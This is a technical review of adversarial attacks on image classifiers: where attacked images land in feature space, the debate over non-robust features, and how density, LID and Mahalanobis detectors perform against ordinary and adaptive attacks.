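An untargeted attack does not choose a false class in advance, but its images still end up in some classes much more often than in others. DeepFool's rule for finding the nearest boundary shows what matters. If the features could move freely, the distance from a truck image to the boundary with class $k$ would be

$$\frac{z_{truck} - z_k}{\|w_k - w_{truck}\|}$$

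Suppose the truck logit is 9, the car logit is 5 and the bird logit is 4. Cars and trucks share many features, so their weight vectors may be only 6 apart, while the bird and truck vectors may be 12 apart. Dividing each logit gap by the distance between the weight vectors puts the car boundary 4/6 = 0.67 away and the bird boundary 5/12 = 0.42 away. The bird boundary is closer, even though the car logit is higher.

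In practice, attacked images usually end up in a class similar to their own. Rozenberg and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, measured the distances between its class means and attacked it with an untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. Trucks tended to be classified as cars and dogs as cats, in each case the class with the nearest mean. The match was not perfect, and Rozenberg and colleagues caution that the distance between means gives "only partial information" about the false class. As the car and bird example shows, the result also depends on the image's own logits and on the weights. It depends too on how easily the attack can shift each feature by changing pixels.

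These results also suggest that Mao and colleagues' plots of trucks misclassified as birds may show a fairly unusual outcome for an attacked truck. The truck class mean is closer to the car mean than to the bird mean, so trucks misclassified as cars could be positioned differently within their false class.

In a fully collapsed network, the class means are all equally far apart, and at the exact truck mean the gradient gives all nine false classes equal weight. A real image always has a slightly higher logit for some false class, and the softmax magnifies the difference. If the bird logit is 2 higher than the car logit, bird gets $e^2$ (about seven) times as much weight in the gradient as car. A lead of 5 gives it nearly 150 times as much. Each step along the gradient tends to increase the lead, so a small initial difference can determine which class the image ends up in. This explains why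 an attack that only lowers the probability of "truck" still moves each image towards a single false class, and not into the empty space between classes.

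## Do attacked images carry real features of the false class?

An attacked truck could end up among the birds without containing anything that real birds have in common, because the loss keeps pushing it towards "bird" after the label flips. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that images from standard attacks do contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help to tell birds from trucks, even in new photographs. They tested this by training networks on images whose labels all looked wrong.

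### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues call any function $f$ that turns an image into a number a feature, so each entry in a network's feature vector counts as one. They scale every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and give their definitions for two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \geq \rho, \qquad \rho > 0$$

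It is robustly useful if some correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \geq \gamma, \qquad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on natural images, but an attacker can wipe out or reverse its correlation with the label.

Suppose a classifier has to tell trucks (+1) from birds (−1) using two independent measurements. Shape averages +1 for trucks and −1 for birds, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages +0.05 for trucks and −0.05 for birds, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either measurement alone classifies 84% of images correctly, and after scaling both have a usefulness of 0.71. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the worst-case correlation falls to 0.57 for shape but to −2.1 for texture, so texture then indicates the wrong class.

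Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two. The best linear classifier here weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 1 for shape and 20 for texture. Using both measurements raises accuracy to 92%, but the classifier is now much more sensitive to texture than to shape, and a tiny change can reverse the texture.

### Training on wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. They then used 100 steps of PGD to push each training image towards a target class, and labelled the result as that class. The total change to each image had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

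Ilyas and colleagues built two datasets like this. In the random-label set, they drew each target class at random. In the shifted-label set, the target was always the next class in the list, so they labelled aeroplanes "car" and cars "bird". To a person, both sets look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. They trained new networks on each set and tested them on natural images with their true labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones.

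| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% and 11%. The shifted-label result is more surprising because every picture of a car in that training set is labelled "bird", so a network that relied on what people see would classify natural images of cars as birds and score close to zero. The images labelled "car" all show aeroplanes, and only the faint change made by the attack connects them with cars. Since the networks could recognise natural images of cars after training, that change must share some features with those images.

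The networks also scored 55% (random labels) and 44% (shifted labels) on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set, so the result does not depend on quirks of the usual test images.

The random-label result has a weakness, because the attack may also shift robust features slightly. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, explain this with an example much like this one. Suppose shape is +1 for every truck and −1 for every bird, and the attack moves it by 0.1 towards the new label. With random labels, the images labelled "truck" are half trucks and half birds, so their average shape is +0.1, while the average for those labelled "bird" is −0.1. A network could learn this faint but consistent signal. With shifted labels, all the images labelled "truck" are birds with a shape of −0.9, so shape is associated with the wrong class and cannot help on natural images.

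Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leak by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on natural CIFAR-10 images after training on the random-label set, but only 6.8% after training on the shifted-label set. Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, which is the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63%, and the leak in the random-label set accounts for at least a quarter of its accuracy above guessing. The shifted-label set is therefore the stronger evidence.

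As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the same datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should rely much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on the shifted-label version got only 5.8% of natural images right and gave the shifted label to 65.5% of them, because it had learned from what the training pictures visibly showed. When the attacked network was undefended, the new network got 43.7% right and gave the shifted label to 16.2%.

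Eric Wallace raises another objection, that the new network may just be copying the old one through the attacked images. Engstrom and colleagues answer that they already had this copying of features in mind, and that it could help on natural test images only if the features are informative there. This seems right, because copying describes how the new network learns but doesn't explain why what it learns works on unattacked photographs.

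### Replications and limits

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the random-label version of the experiment on five medical image datasets, with a budget of 4/255, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides (guessing gives 11%) and 82% on chest X-rays (guessing gives 50%). Some of this may be leakage, because the labels were random. The features were also fragile, since blurring the test images, adding noise or changing the contrast reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing on every dataset except the X-rays.

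In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) question whether such patterns should be called features. They built images containing mainly non-robust features and trained networks on them using ordinary supervised training and three methods that learn without labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy after training on natural images. On Tiny ImageNet, this ratio was 0.65 for supervised training but only 0.07 for contrastive learning (which learns to match altered copies of the same picture) and 0.14 for diffusion models (which learn to remove noise). For robust features, the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.88 across the four methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training.

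However, the low scores are partly expected, because a method that uses no labels is unlikely to pick up a faint pattern when the rest of the picture shows something else. The results show that non-robust features are useful only in a narrow range of settings, but a pattern that helps classify new photographs still carries information about the class.

The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes non-robust features that are artefacts of the dataset from those that respond to small patterns tied to things people can recognise.

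### What this implies about where attacked images land

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, an attacked truck lands among the birds because it resembles a bird in the features the network uses. Another of their datasets tests this more directly. They altered each training image so that its penultimate-layer features matched those of a second, randomly paired image, much as Sabour and colleagues had done, and then gave it the second image's label. A new network trained on these images classified 87.7% of natural CIFAR-10 images correctly.

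Sabour and colleagues could bring images just as close together in a network with random weights, so closeness in feature space is not evidence of a real resemblance. The relabelling experiment supplies that evidence for trained networks. (The 87.7% probably includes some leakage from robust features, because the pairing was random and nothing limited the size of the change.)

An attacked image can resemble a bird in this sense and still be away from the centre of the bird class. In the example with shape and texture, an average truck has a score of 1 × 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, and an average bird has a score of −2. An attack with a total budget of 0.2 uses nearly all of it to move texture from 0.05 to −0.15. The truck now has the same score as the average bird, but its shape is still two standard deviations from the bird mean, and its texture has overshot the bird mean by two standard deviations.

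The account therefore predicts that attacked images look typical of the false class along the direction that separates the classes, and less typical in other directions. Dong and colleagues' Gaussian test on ImageNet fits this prediction, because it rated attacked images as unusual. Mao and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 fits it less well, because it rated attacked images as more typical than natural images.

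### Attacked images that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without adding useful features. His attack on a network $f$ uses ten other networks $f_i$, trained for the same task from different random starting weights. It looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards the target class $t$, and the second keeps the other networks on the true class $y$. A pattern that helps to recognise birds should affect all the networks, so the second term penalises it and should leave only patterns that exploit quirks of $f$.

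Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attack also succeeds on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelled training, shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

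His images fooled their target network almost every time, but a new network trained on them learned nothing about the false class. A network can therefore place an image in a false class even when the image has no useful feature of that class.

Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features in the data. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet18 was trained until it had memorised nearly all of its 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability in this case came entirely from overfitting.

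Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they claimed only that standard attacks rely on useful features, and that fixing bugs would therefore not be enough. They also point out that networks trained on their shifted-label set follow the non-robust features more than the visible ones (43.7% against 16.2%). Nakkiran's run with ordinary PGD weakens that point, because his network followed the visible content more often (40.4% against 23.7%). Which features a network follows seems to depend on the attack and the details of training.

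The two sides are therefore arguing about proportions, which Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure. They reproduced the relabelling results, then trained four more copies of the attacked network from different starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each attacked image, they calculated

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x) \,\|\, \tilde f(x')\right)}{\rho_{y,t}}$$

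Here $\tilde f$ is the averaged output, $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities, and $\rho_{y,t}$ is the average of that distance over pairs of natural images, one from each class. A score near 1 means that changing $x$ to $x'$ shifts the other networks' averaged output about as much as replacing a real truck with a real bird. A score near 0 means that their output barely changes, so the attack has exploited a quirk of one network.

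With small budgets, a sizeable share of the successful attacks on undefended networks scored near 0. With larger budgets, most changed features that the other networks also use. Exploiting a quirk seems to take a smaller change than adding a useful feature.

Crawford and colleagues also took images attacked with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD images kept their false label 95% of the time. Images made with Nakkiran's method returned to their true label 86% of the time, as one would expect if they lay in a narrow region of the false class.

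Nakkiran's result also means that feature-space distances measured in the attacked network cannot show whether an image carries real features of the false class. This limit applies to the distances reported by Mao, Su, Sabour and their colleagues, who all measured inside the attacked network. An image that exploits a quirk of that network must cross the boundary there, and may land deep inside the false class. In a second network, that image should stay with its true class, while an image with real bird features should move towards the birds in both. About half of Nakkiran's ordinary PGD images also reached the target class in a new network, which suggests that PGD produces a mixture of the two.

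### Leaving the surface of natural images

Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, so researchers often picture natural images as lying on a thin, curved surface, called the image manifold, within the space of all possible images. Training images constrain a network's behavior on this surface but hardly at all away from it, so an attack might work by moving an image off the surface.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the decision boundary can cross the data surface in the right place and still lie close to it elsewhere, because the boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. They attribute strong vulnerability to overfitting. Their linear classifier is least vulnerable under very strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the classifier simple), when it approaches one that picks the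 nearest class mean.

The texture in the earlier example is also a direction in which images hardly vary, and the boundary tilts strongly along it. The two accounts differ on whether the texture distinguishes trucks from birds outside the training set. Ilyas and colleagues argue that tilting caused by overfitting cannot explain their result, because a chance pattern in the old training set would not help a network recognise new images.

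*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, 2021) explains the relabelling result differently. In this model, training first draws the boundary close to the image manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training image falls on the correct side. If the manifold is pictured as level ground, with "truck" above the boundary and "bird" below it, the boundary dips slightly under each truck and rises slightly over each bird. An attack turns a truck into a "bird" by pushing it a short way down, off the manifold and across the boundary.

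If we train a new network on these lowered trucks, labelled "bird", and on raised birds, labelled "truck", its boundary has to pass above the lowered trucks and below the raised birds. If the boundary again stays close to its training images, natural trucks at ground level will be above it and natural birds below it. The new network will then classify both correctly, even though height does not distinguish natural trucks from natural birds, which all lie at the same level. This is a serious alternative because the reply to Tanay and Griffin does not rule it out. However, it depends on the new boundary passing between the attacked images and the ground, which the labels alone do not guarantee.

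The best direct evidence that attacks push images off the manifold comes from artificial images. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) generated pictures of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether a curve crosses itself. Because they controlled the process that drew the curves, they could attack an image by changing the curve, which keeps the image on the manifold, or by changing the pixels. After training on 66 million images, the network was 98.75% accurate. The most effective attack on the curves lowered this to 94.8%, while a pixel attack that was hard to see lowered it to 12.9%. The remaining on-manifold errors were mostly on difficult images, such as curves that only just crossed. For this task, nearly all the vulnerability lies off the manifold, but photographs may contain many more faint patterns that correlate with a class than drawings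 of curves do.

Off-manifold accounts describe an image's position in pixel space and make only a weak prediction about feature space. A network can map an unnatural image to any point, including the middle of the bird cluster, so finding an attacked image there is not evidence against these accounts. They do suggest that attacked images will often differ from real birds in directions in which natural images hardly vary, and some detectors rely on this idea. Dong and colleagues' Gaussian test and the extreme logits that Ozbulak and colleagues found both support this prediction.

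Adversarial training should also reduce the tilt. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019), Kim, Seo and Jeon found that attacked images lay closer to the image manifold when the network had been trained against stronger attacks.

### Interference between stored features

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. This is called superposition. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ (of length 1) and strength $a_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

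$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It usually stays small in natural images because few features are active at once. But if 50 features each overlap with "wing" by 0.1, an attack that raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the reading for "wing", even though the image contains no wing.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested this in small linear networks with fewer dimensions than classes. The changes PGD found closely matched those predicted from the overlaps between features, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the overlaps disappeared and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks in up to 98% of cases when the data forced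 the networks to arrange their features alike, and in 5% when it did not.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They explain the relabelling result by saying that attacks activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful on natural images. They concede that they cannot yet change the amount of superposition in a real network to test its effect on robustness.

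On this account, an attacked truck has a strong reading for "bird" but also many unrelated features that a real bird would not have. Stevinson and colleagues expect such images to lie off the manifold, because natural images do not combine features in this way. Gorton and Lewis found some evidence for this in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the last stage of the network, natural images activated 126 entries on average, compared with 351 for PGD images.

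That is evidence against the idea that attacked images are ordinary members of the false class. It is weaker evidence for interference, since a dictionary fitted to natural images might need extra entries to describe any unnatural input. A simpler one-step attack activated only 128 entries, so the effect also depends on the attack.

The evidence from larger classifiers is mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and checked whether the overlaps between class weight vectors predicted how an attack would affect the eight classes other than its source and target. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the features into two dimensions, but only 0.16 with ten.

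Neural collapse may explain the drop. In a fully collapsed network, each of the other class vectors overlaps equally with the source and the target, so $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s) = 0$ and interference from those classes has no net effect on the choice between the two. PGD still fools such networks on every image. If superposition is responsible for these errors, the interference must occur among features in earlier layers, where Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results.

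## Detecting attacked images by where they land

Several detectors assume that attacked images land in sparse regions outside the false class, and they caught most ordinary attacks. Their success is unexpected if attacked trucks land in the middle of the birds, where position should not distinguish them from real birds. Three of these detectors became standard points of comparison. Each uses an already trained network to compute a number from an image's features that should be unusual if the image has been attacked.

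### Three measures of an unusual position

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, start from the idea that an attack pushes an image off the surface of natural images. They expect its features to move "towards (but not onto)" the false class. To test whether an image $x$ lies among the natural images of its predicted class $t$, they calculate a kernel density at the last hidden layer:

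$$K(x, X_t) = \sum_{x_i \in X_t} \exp\left(-\frac{\|h(x) - h(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of training images of class $t$, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With a bandwidth of 1, a bird one unit away adds 0.37 to the density and a bird two units away adds 0.02. An attacked truck slightly outside the bird cluster therefore gets a much lower score than a typical bird.

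On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues compared each attacked image's density in its false class with the original image's density in its own class. They used the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, in two versions. The attacked image had the lower density in 76% of cases when BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and in 99% when it ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary.

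Feinman and colleagues expected the density to miss attacked images very close to the false class, so they added a measure of the network's uncertainty. They ran the network 50 times on each image, each time switching off a random half of the units in certain layers, and recorded how much its output varied. The output varied more for the attacked image than for the original in 83% of cases when the BIM attack stopped early, but in only 4% when it kept going.

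So the images from the longer runs were in sparse regions, although the network was unusually sure of their labels. Overshoot would produce this combination, because an image that has gone past the birds is far from both the boundary and any bird. These attacks could overshoot further than most. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the average change had a Euclidean length of 2.14, whereas a budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows at most 1.74.

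Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, point out that two images can have the same density but differently arranged neighbours. They measure how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In a space of $m$ dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by $2^m$, so fast growth indicates many dimensions. If $r_i$ is the distance to an image's $i$-th nearest neighbour, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) estimated from $k$ neighbours is

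$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \cdots + \log(r_k/r_k)}$$

Suppose an image's four nearest neighbours are 1, 2, 3 and 4 units away. The LID estimate is 1.7. If the image moves ten units in a direction perpendicular to all of them, the distances become 10.05, 10.20, 10.44 and 10.77 by Pythagoras' theorem. The estimate rises to 26 because the members of a cluster are all about equally far from a point well outside it. The same move leaves the image's own neighbour probabilities in t-SNE unchanged, so LID can detect a displacement that doesn't show in a t-SNE plot.

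Ma and colleagues computed one LID value per layer, using the 20 nearest neighbours among 100 natural images for CIFAR-10. They trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, on these values to separate attacked images from natural and noisy ones. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% for a one-step attack to 99.8% for BIM with a fixed number of steps. It outperformed kernel density and dropout uncertainty, alone or together, in all 15 combinations of attack and dataset.

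The third measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used to detect both attacked images and images unlike anything in the training set. They fit a Gaussian to each class, with a separate mean but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and score an image by its distance to the nearest class:

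$$\min_c\,(h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c) = \min_c \sum_i \frac{y_{i,c}^2}{\lambda_i}$$

The right-hand side splits the image's displacement from the class mean into components along perpendicular directions. The component along direction $i$ is $y_{i,c}$, and natural images vary around their class means in that direction with variance $\lambda_i$. A displacement of one unit adds 1 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but 100 where it is 0.1.

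Lee and colleagues calculate this score at several layers and again combine the scores with logistic regression. Before measuring, they change the image's pixels slightly to bring it closer to its nearest class, which makes normal and abnormal images easier to tell apart. They compared all three measures on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, pairing kernel density with the network's confidence in its answer. The first four columns below give the AUC when the detector had trained on the same kind of attack that it faced, and the last three give the AUC when it had trained only on a one-step attack.

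| AUC (%) | One-step | BIM | DeepFool | C&W | BIM, unseen | DeepFool, unseen | C&W, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 81.2 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 55.9 | 16.2 | 76.8 | 56.3 |
| LID | 99.7 | 96.3 | 88.5 | 82.2 | 95.4 | 71.9 | 77.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.9 | 99.6 | 91.6 | 95.8 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 93.9 |

### How a central image can still look unusual

A high AUC alone does not show that attacked images lie in sparse regions, because the detectors learn from examples which values indicate an attack. If attacked images were unusually central, a detector could learn to flag central images. Ma and colleagues found such a reversal with dropout uncertainty. A detector trained on one-step attacks had an AUC of only 2.7% on the longer BIM runs, because the network's uncertainty was lower for those images than for natural ones. Training on BIM images raised the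 AUC to 97.3%. The 82% and 16% in the first row of the table probably have the same cause.

LID and Mahalanobis distance don't depend on this kind of reversal, at least for BIM, since they still worked well after training only on one-step attacks. If attacked images are also close to the false class mean, there must be another reason these methods detect them. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found an explanation in the directions in which natural images hardly vary.

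They took the 512 features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and ranked the directions by how much the natural images varied along them. A classifier that used only the top nine directions was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512. With only the other 503, accuracy was 20.5%. Nine directions were presumably enough because ten class means, measured from their common average, span at most nine dimensions. Images altered by a one-step attack varied more than natural ones even in the directions where natural images varied little, which contribute little to the label.

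Kamoi and Kobayashi then removed the classes from the detector, measuring each image's distance to the mean of all training images with a single covariance matrix. On the same network, the AUC fell from 95.9% to 95.8% for C&W images and from 91.4% to 91.0% for DeepFool images. Also leaving out the nine widest directions lowered these only to 95.3% and 90.9%. On CIFAR-10, then, the detector seems to work almost as well without measuring an image's distance from its false class mean. The class means mattered more on CIFAR-100, where removing them lowered the AUC for DeepFool images from 85.3% to 73.5%.

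The two kinds of distance can disagree. Suppose, for example, that natural birds have a standard deviation of 1 in each of nine wide directions and 0.05 in each of 503 narrow ones, and that attacked trucks deviate from the bird mean half as much as birds do in the wide directions and twice as much in the narrow ones.

| Typical image | Euclidean distance to the bird mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
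|---|---|---|
| Natural bird | 3.2 | 512 |
| Attacked truck | 2.7 | 2,014 |

The attacked truck is closer to the centre than a typical bird, but its Mahalanobis score is four times as high. Such an image would be easy to detect, even though it would support Mao and colleagues' description of attacked images as central. It would also fit the accounts in which an attack moves an image off the surface of natural images.

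This does not fully explain why the Gaussian test in Mao and colleagues' preprint rated attacked CIFAR-10 images as more typical than natural ones. They may have fitted the Gaussians partly to attacked images, which would widen the narrow directions and reduce the penalty for deviating along them. In the example above, that would shrink the gap between trucks and birds but not reverse it.

How well detection works also depends on the layer. In Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, LID hardly separated attacked from natural images in the convolutional layers, began to separate them in the later, fully connected layers, and worked best at the output. Lee and colleagues, however, found that Mahalanobis scores from lower layers often worked better than those from the last layer, for example against DeepFool.

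Pócoš and colleagues found that an attacked truck keeps mostly truck neighbours in the early layers, so a measure based on neighbour distances should detect little there. A Mahalanobis distance, however, can detect a small displacement in a direction in which features vary little, even when the neighbours stay the same. Siddiqui and Breuel's finding that early features differ statistically between attacked and natural images is consistent with this.

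Researchers still use the Mahalanobis distance, mainly to detect unfamiliar images. *MahaVar* (2026) measures an image's distance to each class mean and adds the variance of these distances to the score. A natural image tends to be close to one class mean and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot. The distances vary less for images from other datasets, which are not as clearly closest to one mean. *MahaVar* explains this pattern through neural collapse.

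*MahaVar* tests unfamiliar images, not attacked ones, and its reasoning suggests that the new signal would not help much with attacks. An attacked truck that lands near the bird mean is close to one class mean and far from many others, just as a real bird is. *MahaVar* also scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances, which would hide the unusual length of the vector for an image that has overshot its false class.

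### Attackers who know about the detector

All the results above come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows that a detector uses a score $q(x)$ can add that score to the loss and look for an image that fools the classifier while keeping $q$ normal. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, did this for ten detectors, including kernel density, from seven papers and evaded all of them. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Six had already performed much worse than expected against a strong attack that was not designed to evade them.

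Carlini and Wagner conclude that the properties researchers thought were intrinsic to attacked images are not. Attacked images often have unusual densities because an ordinary attack's loss function does not discourage such densities. Carlini and Wagner also found that using the most obvious loss function for an adaptive attack often makes a detector look much stronger than it is.

LID is probably an example. Ma and colleagues added LID at the layer before softmax to the loss of a C&W attack, and the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images and 96% of CIFAR-10 images even when the detector used only that layer. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed the same year that an attacker could evade the detector without targeting LID, by raising the attack's confidence setting $\kappa$. Ma and colleagues had tested only low-confidence images.

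A defender might reply that the detector should train on high-confidence images too. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tried this with C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, training a new detector for each confidence setting on attacks with that same setting:

| Confidence setting $\kappa$ | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
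| Attacked images detected | 89% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| AUC | 99% | 94% | 83% | 83% | 83% |

A single detector trained on all five settings together did worse, with detection rates between 42% and 45% at every setting. Even at a setting of 0, a related attack that penalises the sum of the pixel changes could evade the detector more than half the time. Images made on a different network could also evade it. On MNIST, at the highest setting, about two thirds of these images fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

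Where the images land may explain the drop. At a setting of 0, an attacked truck stops just past the boundary, where its nearest neighbours come from more than one class. Ma and colleagues argue that this mix gives a high LID. A higher setting pushes the truck in among the birds, where its neighbours should be arranged more like those of a real bird. The long BIM runs, which LID detected almost perfectly, may have pushed images past the false class. Neither paper measured distances to the class mean, so this is only a plausible reading. If it is right, the detector is weakest when attacked images land inside the false class.

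The Mahalanobis detector does no better against attacks designed to evade it. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (Joe, Hamm and colleagues, 2020) tested it and LID against versions of PGD that also optimised each detector's score. The thresholds were set so that 1% of natural images would trigger false alarms. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), untargeted attacks succeeded against both detectors on essentially every image. Targeted attacks succeeded 98% of the time against the Mahalanobis detector and 96% against LID. Joe and colleagues were promoting a rival detector, but they used the original developers' code and trained networks, and their LID result agrees with the earlier ones.

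### Giving attacked images a cluster of their own

Joe and colleagues attribute these failures to attacked images lying among the natural images of the false class, where no distance threshold can separate the two. They trained a network on MNIST to place images of each digit near a fixed centre, then used targeted PGD with a budget of 0.3 to move images towards the centres of other digits. In a t-SNE plot, the attacked images formed clusters that overlapped with the natural ones.

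This first experiment is weak evidence about where attacks usually go, because the attack directly minimised the distance to the false centre. Joe and colleagues found similar overlaps in an ordinary MNIST classifier and in three existing detectors, including LID. Those plots are more relevant, but they are also t-SNE plots, which show neighbours much better than distances. Kamoi and Kobayashi's results show that two clusters can overlap in most directions and still be separable in a few hundred narrow ones, so overlap can't be the whole reason that detectors fail. An adaptive attack can also create new overlap by lowering whatever score the detector uses.

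The remedy is to retrain the network so that attacked images land outside the false class. Mao and colleagues' triplet loss is designed to pull them back towards the true class, whereas Joe and colleagues add a separate cluster for successful attacks.

The centres of all clusters are fixed before training. With ten classes and 20 features, the centre of the first class has $M$ in the first two features and zero in the rest, the centre of the second has $M$ in the next two, and so on. If each class has $l$ features of its own, any two class centres are $M\sqrt{2l}$ apart. The centre for attacked images is the origin, which is $M\sqrt{l}$ from every class centre.

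The network gives an image the label of the nearest class centre. If the distance to that centre exceeds the class's threshold, the network instead rejects the image as attacked. Each threshold lets through 99% of the natural images of its class. An attacker therefore has to move an image to within the threshold distance of a false class's centre, because crossing the boundary between two classes is no longer enough.

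Training alternates between attacking the network and updating it:

1. PGD moves each training image towards the nearest false centre, rechecking at every step which centre that is.
2. If the attacked image gets inside the false class's threshold, it counts as a success and receives the label "attacked". Otherwise it keeps its true label.
3. The network updates its weights to bring every image, natural or attacked, closer to the centre for its label.

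The next update therefore moves an attacked truck that lands among the birds towards the origin, and moves one that fails to reach any class back towards the trucks. Successful attacks become rare as training goes on, so they would have almost no effect on an ordinary average of the loss. Joe and colleagues instead average the loss over successful attacks separately and give that average the same weight as the average over all other images.

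Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten detectors, including a similar one, a network retrained with an extra class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of ordinary attacks on MNIST, but when they attacked the retrained network directly, they succeeded every time with changes only about 10% larger. That network was retrained on attacks against the original network, whereas Joe and colleagues generate new attacks against the current network throughout training, as in adversarial training.

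They tested the result with adaptive PGD, trying several step sizes and up to 1,000 steps, and kept the most successful attack. The table gives the percentage of images on which an untargeted attack changed the label and avoided detection. The second row shows a version without the extra cluster, in which all attacked images keep their true labels. For the last two rows, Joe and colleagues turned adversarially trained networks into detectors by rejecting images that the networks classified with low confidence.

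| Attack success (%) | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 | CIFAR-10, 0.03 | CIFAR-10, 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cluster | 1 | 51 | 40 | 61 |
| Without the extra cluster | 6 | 85 | 55 | 89 |
| Adversarial training | 3 | 94 | 44 | 80 |
| TRADES | 1 | 95 | 40 | 82 |

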